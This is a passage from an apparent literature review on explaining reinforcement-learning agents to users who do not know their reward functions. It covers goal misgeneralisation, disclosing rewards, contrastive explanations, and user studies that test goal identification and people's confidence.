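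Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that rare exceptions may not be enough in general. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, an agent that ignores it loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training barely penalises this behaviour. The paper proposes training agents to limit their worst-case loss instead of maximising their average reward, and proves that this protects against the problem.

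*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what agents pursue when the training reward no longer determines which goal to choose. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes. Most learned one goal, such as a blue diamond, and then a second, such as a red cross. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 pairs of objects. Each agent's choices were consistent enough that, after scoring the objects based on some of those choices, Brown and Young could predict its more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs.

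Those preferences depended on more than the latest reward function. Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second, and reversing the order of the goals could significantly change their preferences. Shape generally influenced them more than colour, but a maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues favoured colour. After learning to reach a yellow line, it chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So a user can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will favour. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one type of network in simple mazes, so the patterns may differ in other settings. Still, someone who knew only that an agent was last rewarded for reaching red crosses would not know that it might also head for diamonds.

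### The case for disclosing the reward

Disclosing rewards settles some questions that behaviour can't, even without a formula. Suppose the owner knows that only steps, arrivals and falls count, and watches three simulated runs labelled with their total rewards: 12 for arriving in eight steps, 16 for arriving in four, and −52 for a fall on step 2. The first two differ by four steps and 4 points, so each step subtracts 1 point. Arriving therefore adds 20, and a fall subtracts 50. The owner can work out the whole reward function from these three clips, whereas any number of unlabelled trips on the same floor would show only that the penalty for a fall is above 2.6.

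*Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) generates pairs of labelled clips automatically. In one illustration, a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving, which suggests that the reward function discourages swerving. A statistical model standing in for a human learned a good deal, but not everything, about the reward function from such pairs. Wehner did not test the pairs on people.

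Goal misgeneralisation weakens the case for relying on disclosure of the reward function alone. A user who knew that the CoinRun agent earned points only for the coin would wrongly expect it to fetch a coin from the middle of a level. A user who had only watched the training levels would be no better off, because an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is to run right behave identically there. Similarly, if every slippery floor in the charger robot's training had a carpet on it, the robot might have learned to avoid carpets. An owner who knew the penalty for falls would expect it to cross a carpet on a safe floor. A clip of it avoiding the carpet would correct that expectation, but the owner still couldn't tell whether avoiding carpets was itself the robot's goal or the robot predicted that it would fall on them.

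The reward function and the recordings are therefore most useful together. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numerical reward. Knowing the reward also helps people decide which demonstrations to ask for. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and found that the agent had not learned to seek it. Someone who didn't know that the agent was rewarded for reaching the coin would have had no reason to try that.

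## Whether comparison with an alternative helps users

An owner who had the charger robot's reward function and its recordings would still have to work out which parts answer their question. Many methods narrow the search by comparing what the agent did with something else it could have done. Their designers usually cite how people explain things to each other, but few studies have tested the comparison itself.

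### The argument from everyday explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and found broad support for Hilton's view that a "why" question implicitly asks why one thing happened rather than another. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but not if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. Similarly, "it needed to charge" doesn't explain why a robot took the long route to its charger, since both routes lead there. Its owner needs a reason that is true of only one route, such as the risk of a fall.

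An answer that gives only the difference is shorter, and the explainer doesn't need to know every cause to give it. Miller takes the second point from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A program that labels a picture as a beetle rather than a spider can cite the six legs and ignore the wings and eyes. The alternative a person names also shows which part of the agent's behaviour they don't understand. Miller adds that people "seem to be cognitively wired to process contrastive explanations", and so may find them more intuitive than complete explanations, even when a complete one would be manageable.

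The literature that Miller reviews also gives reasons to doubt that a comparison always helps. Knowing how two options differ is useful only to someone who understands the alternative. Two other philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, deny that every "why" question has an unstated alternative, because people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. A visitor who has never seen the house might ask about the robot's route without having another in mind. If told that the short route carries a 19% risk of a fall, they would only ask what the short route is. Even someone who knows the alternative has to make an effort to recall it and combine it with the difference.

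### Comparison with a memorised policy

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether that effort outweighs the benefit of a shorter explanation. Participants memorised how a player called Alice moves through a 20 by 20 grid maze. She goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and stays put if that move is blocked. Participants then used decision trees to predict the moves of another player, Bob.

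Every branch of a complete tree ends in an action, while a branch of a contrastive tree ends in an action only where Bob and Alice differ, and otherwise in "same as Alice". Suppose Bob moves left whenever his horizontal position is above 15 and copies Alice everywhere else. The contrastive tree needs two endings, "left" and "same as Alice". The complete tree needs five because it includes Alice's full rule, even what happens when she is blocked. The contrastive tree is smaller, but a reader who reaches "same as Alice" must remember her rule and apply it.

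Narayanan and colleagues generated Bob's policies from random rules. They trained both kinds of tree on sampled positions, and kept only policies for which both trees were at least 99% accurate. Small trees had four or five endings and large ones had nine or ten. Of the 87 people who took part, 36 failed the practice questions twice and were excluded. The other 51 each predicted eight moves, four with each kind of tree:

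| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Faster answers | Rated easier | Correct answers (complete, contrastive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86%, 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83%, 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90%, 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84%, 92% |

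None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Complete trees were generally more effective than contrastive trees of the same size or larger, and no worse than smaller ones. When tested halfway through, 98% of participants applied Alice's rule correctly, so they had not forgotten it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping the rule in mind while reading the tree may have slowed people down.

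The bottom row matters most because contrastive explanations are supposed to be shorter. About 50 answers for each kind of tree are too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit there. Narayanan and colleagues also suspect that contrastive trees would compare better with complete trees that are too large to fit on a screen.

The experiment is a better test of two ways to describe a policy than of two ways to explain one. Bob's rules were random, so he had no reward function and no reasons for his moves. Participants also had no particular reason to expect Bob to behave like Alice, whereas Miller's argument is about an alternative that the person expected. Miller also focuses on explanations of particular events, but a whole policy is a general pattern.

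### A survey about one simple grid

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations for their grid world with the forest, traps and monster. Each explanation covered either the agent's next action or its whole policy, and gave either every consequence or only the contrast with the second-best action or policy. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that most helped them understand the agent, then said which properties had guided their choices. They preferred explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave ample information.

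Van der Waa and colleagues found that people preferred ample information, which seems to conflict with the idea that a good answer gives only the difference. However, they did not report how often people chose a contrastive example over a complete one, or test whether people understood the agent. They also point out that the best next move was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial.

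### Showing the rejected action on screen

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, a method that shows the alternative on video so that users don't have to remember it. COViz adapts the program that looked for disagreements between two agents. At each state, it makes the agent take its second-best action once and then follow its own policy for a few steps, whereas the earlier program switched to a second agent. It ranks the results much as that program did, by the difference between the agent's values at the ends of the two paths. In the driving simulator, a red rectangle splits off from the agent's car to show where the car would have gone.

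This isn't quite a contrastive explanation by Miller's standard. Miller argues that two complete explanations don't take advantage of a contrastive question, because the user still has to find the difference between them.

A comparison can also fail to help users if the alternative is poorly chosen. At the charger robot's fork, the second-best action is to wait, not to take the short route. COViz would show the robot pausing for one step and then taking the safe route, so the owner would learn nothing about falls. Amitai and colleagues had a similar problem when they selected driving situations by differences in Q-values. The car tended to return to its original path after one forced action, which made the two futures almost identical. For future work, they suggest forcing a sequence of actions or letting users pick the alternative.

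Two studies tested COViz with three driving agents that earned different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four situations for each agent, then judged which of two types of reward the agent prioritized. In the first study, each person saw one kind of explanation. In the second, each person saw all three kinds, ending with the combination of the other two.

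| What participants saw | Correct in first study (115 people) | Correct in second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining COViz with the bars was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, and significantly better than ordinary clips in the first. COViz alone and the bars alone did not differ significantly. Amitai and colleagues report no test of COViz alone against ordinary clips, which would have tested most directly whether seeing the alternative helps. They describe the scores for each explanation alone as better than random, which is puzzling if each question had only two possible answers, since guessing would then score 50%.

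The combined display also had reward bars for both actions, whereas participants who saw only reward bars saw them just for the chosen action. Some or all of the improvement may have come from comparing the bars, with the video adding little. The result still favours comparison, but it doesn't show that people need to watch what would have happened after the rejected action.

People's preferences did not match their performance. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first, and 26 ranked the combination last, although participants gave the best answers when they used it. One participant called the combination "too confusing". This mismatch is a good reason not to treat the preferences in the survey by van der Waa and colleagues as evidence of understanding.

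### More recent tests

The closest test of who should choose the alternative comes from research on decision support rather than reinforcement learning. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters. In one example, a simulated AI recommended pilates for a retired woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed all the reasons for pilates, while a contrastive one said that many people would choose resistance training but that pilates does more for flexibility.

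Some participants saw an alternative predicted from other people's choices, and some saw a random one. Others made their own choice first, which then became the alternative. After 14 tasks, everyone completed five more without help. These are their scores, adjusted for how well they did at the start:

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct without help afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
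| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice | 43% |
| Comparison with a predicted choice | 47% |

Only the predicted alternative was significantly better than the one-sided explanation. Its leads over the random alternative (p = 0.09) and the person's own choice were not significant. People who had to choose first felt less competent than those who saw a comparison before deciding, perhaps because they then saw their answer criticised. People followed about 58% of the wrong recommendations whether they saw one-sided explanations or predicted alternatives, so comparison did not make them more sceptical. The test measured what people learned about exercise, not about the system advising them.

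A badly chosen alternative can remove information that a user wants from an explanation. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied agents that follow explicit goals and plans instead of learning from reward. In one scenario, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it. The explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip, because that would be true either way. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects that they had never considered tossing.

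Winikoff's 104 participants significantly preferred contrastive explanations in two of six scenarios and full explanations in another two. Participants who received contrastive explanations trusted the agents more than those who received full ones, but neither group trusted the agents significantly more than participants who received no explanation. The study did not test whether participants could predict what the agents would do.

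*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) compares situations instead of actions. Its method shows the user what the world would have had to look like for the agent to do the right thing. In a study of 70 people, agents failed to make coffee because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants who saw the expected scenes identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw only the recordings. But the second group received no explanation, so the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the comparison.

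*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) studies how people compare an agent before and after it has learned from their feedback, which users have a practical reason to do. Side-by-side clips chosen to highlight the contrast helped people judge the change more accurately than the other clip selections tested. They also counteracted people's tendency to assume that feedback always improves an agent.

### What could explain the conflicting results

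Comparison probably did poorly in the maze study more because it relied on memory than because the trees described a whole policy. The clips in *Assessing Policy Updates* and the earlier clips of disagreements between two Frogger agents also compared whole policies, and both helped people judge which agent was better. Those studies showed both policies on the screen, while participants in the maze study had to supply one from memory.

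The evidence on who should pick the alternative is weaker. The pancake example and the exercise study both suggest that the alternative should be one the user might have had in mind. In the exercise study, asking users for the alternative had no measurable advantage over predicting it well. Saulières lists six works that compare an agent's course of action with an alternative, and only two of them take the alternative from the user's question.

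No study has varied these factors separately. Researchers could do so with the charger robot by first asking participants what they expected it to do. Half would then see a comparison with their own alternative, and half a comparison with another participant's. Both groups would see the same alternatives overall, so any difference between them would come from whether the alternative was the participant's own. Within each group, some people would have the alternative on screen and others would have to remember it. Some would ask about a single trip, and others about the robot's behaviour on many different floors.

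Another group would need a complete explanation containing the same facts about both routes, to separate the benefit of comparison from the benefit of extra information. All participants would then predict which route the robot would take after its owner had repaired the floor and retrained the robot.

Such an experiment would have to be large. The gap between predicted and random alternatives in the exercise study was 0.26 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size, the experiment would need about 230 people in each of two groups, which is more than Narayanan, van der Waa or Amitai and their colleagues had in any of their studies.

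## What users understood when they were tested

Asking people to predict the robot's route after a repair would show whether they understood why it takes the long way. Most papers that propose an explanation don't test it on people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* reports that only 16 of the 74 papers covered by the 2024 version of the survey by Milani and colleagues included user studies. Existing studies measure different things, and people can do well on some of the tests without knowing anything about what the agent's training rewarded.

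### Five kinds of test

| Test | A question for the charger robot's owner | Why an owner who knows nothing about falls might still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good was this explanation? | A false story about a carpet can sound convincing |
| Trust | Would you rely on this robot? | The robot has always arrived |
| Action prediction | Which route will it take tomorrow? | It has taken the long route every day |
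| Choice of the better agent | Which of these two robots would you keep? | One of them arrives more often |
| Goal identification | Does it aim to save time, avoid falls or avoid carpets? | One guess in three is right |

Researchers usually ask people to rate their satisfaction and trust on a five-point scale. These ratings matter because people are unlikely to use an explanation they dislike, but even a careful questionnaire doesn't measure whether they learned anything. Amitai and colleagues used a questionnaire that scored above 0.9 out of 1 for consistency, meaning that people who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others. Yet in their second study, over half the participants gave the lowest rank to the display that had helped them most.

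Ratings also depend on what people already believe. In pilot trials, Narayan noticed that people often rated a test question as more informative when it confirmed what they thought. Someone with the wrong idea about a robot might give a low rating to an example that corrected it. Timing can matter too. In the study for *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants learned how accurate their answers were before giving ratings, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they had done.

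Predictions of an agent's actions can be marked right or wrong, but the value of the test depends on the situations that researchers choose. In Narayan's demanding version, 39 people watched demonstrations and then drew a robot's whole route through grids they had not seen before. Thirty of them returned for another test a day or so later. The grids used disguised symbols so that people could not guess, for example, that mud was bad. None of the three teaching methods led to significantly better predictions, but people did much better with a taxi than with a robot that could save energy by riding a skateboard. The skateboard robot faced closer trade-offs, which are the hardest for a viewer to work out when inferring the reward from behaviour.

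Goal identification directly tests users on what they lack, which is knowledge of the agent's goal. Such tests are rare, partly because few explanations are meant to convey a goal. Rachum and colleagues sorted the papers from three surveys by what each paper explains, and counted 192 on whole policies, 105 on single actions and only 3 on the agent's objective.

### Measuring what people can do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people do, rather than rely on ratings alone. They call this property actionability.

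A game in which a soldier protects a villager from skeletons illustrates the proposed tests. Participants could be asked to predict the soldier's next move or to identify a sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. They could also pick its overall goal from a list, such as protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, or dying as soon as possible. A fourth test asks what would have to change for the soldier to act differently, for example moving the villager three tiles closer. Researchers can also time the answers as a rough measure of effort.

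Each test has drawbacks. Predictions of an agent's next move are easy to check, but a task may take thousands of moves, so predicting one shows little understanding of the agent's larger plan. Sub-goals are more informative, but researchers have to label them by hand because nobody has an objective way to determine an agent's true sub-goal. A goal test requires several agents trained on different reward functions.

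A test also can't evaluate an explanation that contains the answer. Asking users to predict an agent's next move is pointless if the explanation names that move. Similarly, the simplest way to help someone who doesn't know the reward function would be to tell them the goal in words, but a test that asks them to identify the goal can't measure how useful that is.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring a human-agent team's score and how often its members get in each other's way. A team can score well even if the people in it don't understand the agent, so they recommend a comparison group that gets either no explanation or only a plain statement of the agent's next action. They would still collect ratings, because a user with a strong false belief may be worse off than one who got no explanation.

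*XRL-Bench* (2024) uses "objective" differently, reserving it for measures that involve no people, such as how closely an explanation matches the agent. It warns that relying too much on human evaluation can reward explanations for being persuasive. This is a good argument against ratings, but a weaker one against tests with right answers. An explanation can also match the agent perfectly and still be useless to an owner who can't follow it.

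### Identifying Ms. Pac-Man's goal

The most direct test of whether explanations reveal a goal is the one in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, by Mark Towers and colleagues (2025). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward function:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each ghost |
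| Survive | +0.5 for every time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for every time step alive |

The 100 participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose which of the four goals the agent had. They answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. One type was a video of what the agent did after a similar moment in its training. Another was a chart and written summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. The third was a sentence giving the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map of the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. People who guessed would get 25% of the answers right on average, and about 5 in 100 of them would get at least three of the four questions right for a given type of explanation.

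| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 44 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

Only the video worked for all four goals, though better for some than for others. People correctly identified the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the agent that ate dots 40.5%. More answers mistook the dot-eater for the hunter (46) than identified it correctly (41). The two probably look alike in a short clip, since the hunter also eats dots on its way to pills and ghosts.

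The reward forecasts mainly helped people identify the agent that was trying to lose lives. They identified it 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could pick it out by the minus signs without understanding the rest of the chart. If its designers had instead given it 10 points for losing a life, it would still have tried to lose lives, but the minus signs would have disappeared. To tell the other three agents apart, participants had to know how much each event was worth and how often it happened, which someone who has never seen the reward function doesn't know.

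A single move is consistent with almost any goal, because Ms. Pac-Man might go left to reach a dot, chase a ghost or escape from one. People who saw only the next action seem to have assumed that the agent wanted what a sensible player would want. They chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers and "eat dots" in 111. This helps to explain why they identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time but the others only about 23% of the time on average.

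With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every agent. For instance, 37 answers gave eating dots as the goal of the agent that was trying to lose lives. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks may differ in which parts of the screen they treat as important for a given goal. The overall score is close enough to 25% that the maps may have given people no useful information. If the next-action sentence is the baseline, as Gyevnar and Towers propose, the maps did no better than no explanation.

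Both explanations of the future scored higher than both explanations of the next action. This is the only direct comparison of the two approaches on goals, and it doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the explanations also differed in form and a video contains much more information than a sentence. The reward forecasts' advantage also came mostly from one agent. The result is better evidence for showing people what an agent went on to do than for explaining its future in general.

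Participants also had help that a real user would lack. They chose from a list of four goals that always included the right one, and the researchers had designed the goals to produce visibly different behaviour. The charger robot's owner has no such list and may need to distinguish between penalties that produce identical behaviour.

Other features of the study may have lowered the scores. There were only four questions per explanation, and some participants reported that the task or the explanations confused them. Participants took a comprehension check at the start but no attention checks later. The agents had trained for 10 million steps and sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals, which might have been clearer with more training. The answer key was also correct only if each agent had learned the goal its reward function encouraged, and CoinRun showed that this isn't guaranteed.

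### Which objects matter to the agent

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of explanation. Its program alters a game screen just enough that the agent should choose another move. Suppose Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill while a ghost is nearby. If the altered screen has no ghost and Pac-Man now goes straight to the pill, the viewer can infer that the ghost caused the detour.

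To build the program, they collected game screens and grouped them by the action the agent took. They then trained an image generator to turn a screen from one group into a realistic screen from another, changing as little as possible. The generator needs only screens and actions, so it could work for an explainer that lacks the reward function. (The study did use Q-values, but only to choose which screens to show, with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.)

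Many of the altered screens misrepresented how the agent would act. Only 46% to 59% of them, depending on the Pac-Man agent, led it to take the intended action, compared with 20% to 28% for an older method.

The user study compared three agents. One learned from the game's normal scoring, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, another earned points only for power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it stayed alive. For each agent, participants saw five screens with the agent's moves and chose up to two objects as the most important to its strategy. They scored a point if they named the right object and no wrong one, and choosing Pac-Man didn't count either way. Picking one of the other five objects at random would give an average of 0.6 points out of 3.

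| What participants saw | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Screens and moves | 0.80 |
| The same, with altered screens from the older method | 1.18 |
| The same, with altered screens from the new method | 1.65 |

The new method did significantly better than both alternatives. The altered screens helped people work out what each agent had learned to value without giving any information about rewards, which is encouraging for users who do not know the reward function.

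The way Huber and colleagues excluded participants may have exaggerated the gain. Each group started with 30 people. The researchers removed people who rushed, wrote nonsense or never looked at an altered screen, but the last rule couldn't affect the group that saw only the original screens. That group kept all 30 people, while the group with the new method kept 23, who may have been more attentive on average than the people in the other group.

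Huber and colleagues compare their result with earlier studies' scores of 37% for saliency maps and 60% for reward bars. They give their own score as 50%, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. The comparison is rough in any case, because the studies used different tasks.

Knowing what an agent valued did not help people choose between agents. Participants also had to say which agent they would send to score more points and which to survive longer, and the altered screens made no significant difference to their answers. The agent rewarded for staying alive lasted 6,490 steps on average and scored 944 points, while the one trained on normal scoring lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036 points. Huber and colleagues point out that people often expect the longer-lived agent to collect more points. Participants therefore had to know the game as well as the agents to choose well.

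### What current papers measure

Recent papers still tend to test users on something easier than understanding the agent. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) copies a trained agent's policy into a decision tree. For Ms. Pac-Man, a neural network first reduces the screen to 16 unnamed numerical features. One path through the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97, then whether feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends in "action 7".

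In the human study, 50 participants worked out the tree's action in four situations. Qian and colleagues recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Someone could get all four answers right without knowing what any of the numbers meant, so the task tests whether people can follow a flow chart but not whether they understand anything about ghosts, dots or goals. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and plan to address this.

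The trust rating is also hard to interpret. The study was designed to compare clips of the original agent with clips of the tree, but the reported rating covers only the tree. The study therefore gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". The published questions also don't seem to match the published tree. The tree begins with feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12.

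Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) came closer to testing understanding in *CausalXRL*. They showed eight experienced strategy game players a graph of how the numbers of different units affect one another, then asked what would happen a few steps later in a simple game. The players got 8 of 8 answers right with the graph, and 4 of 8 on different questions when they could instead look at earlier moments and see how much each feature mattered. Most of the average ratings were above 4 out of 5.

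The researchers rightly call this evidence exploratory, because with so few answers, a gap that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the graph made no difference. One expert also found two arrows in the graph hard to understand until the experimenter clarified them, and an ordinary user would not have that help. Like the ReShap study, this one didn't ask participants to identify the reward function behind the agent's behaviour.

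### Confidence and accuracy

Towers and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in each choice of goal. This table shows the share of correct answers at each level, leaving out the 44 answers marked "very unconfident":

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 31.2% | 48.9% | 55.9% | 60.3% |
| Forecast of future rewards | 30.6% | 32.6% | 36.9% | 35.5% |
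| Next action | 28.6% | 28.7% | 29.7% | 20.8% |
| Saliency map | 16.9% | 25.2% | 23.8% | 24.4% |

People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right only with the video. With the next-action sentence, they were confident or very confident in more than half of their answers, but only 28% of those were correct. Of the 48 answers they were very confident in, 10 (20.8%) were correct. Guessing would give 12, so this doesn't show that very confident people did worse than chance, but it suggests that their confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

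Ratings of whole explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. Participants rated how well each type had helped them understand the agent's goal, and gave the video 3.56 out of 5 and the next-action sentence 3.50, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and participants may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the goal. The reward forecasts came second for accuracy but last in participants' ratings of confidence, ease and understanding.

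People who spent more total time on the questions tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak (0.325). For the next-action sentences, correct answers tended to take longer than wrong ones, perhaps because people were imagining how the move might serve each goal. The other three types showed no such difference.

Satisfaction ratings can also understate how much an explanation helps. In the study by Huber and colleagues, people who saw only the original screens rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, significantly higher than the 3.20 from people who also saw the older method's altered screens. The new method didn't raise satisfaction either, although it doubled the score for identifying what mattered to the agents. Some participants complained about visual glitches, and the extra effort of comparing two screens may also have put people off.

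People seem to like fluent text even when it doesn't help them understand an agent. They preferred Admoni and colleagues' written summaries to clips, but did not recognise agents significantly better with them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues found no sign that readers could spot invented facts. These results suggest that people's ratings partly reflect how easy an explanation is to take in. If so, choosing explanations by their ratings would favour easy reading over displays that take more work but can teach people more, such as Anderson and colleagues' combination of reward bars and saliency maps.

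The evidence for overconfidence is narrower than Towers and colleagues imply. They describe the studies by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues as also finding high confidence alongside poor performance. But Huber and colleagues measured satisfaction rather than confidence, and in Septon's study the participants who saw reward bars did best but were no more confident than the rest. The clearest figures on misplaced confidence come from the Ms. Pac-Man study itself. There are smaller signs elsewhere, such as the student who grew more confident in a partly correct answer while using ASQ-IT to search an agent's recordings.

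Misplaced confidence is a particular problem for someone who does not know the reward function. Towers and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because they had written the four reward functions. The charger robot's owner can check a prediction about tomorrow's route by waiting a day, but watching the robot's ordinary trips would not correct a false belief that it is avoiding the carpet.
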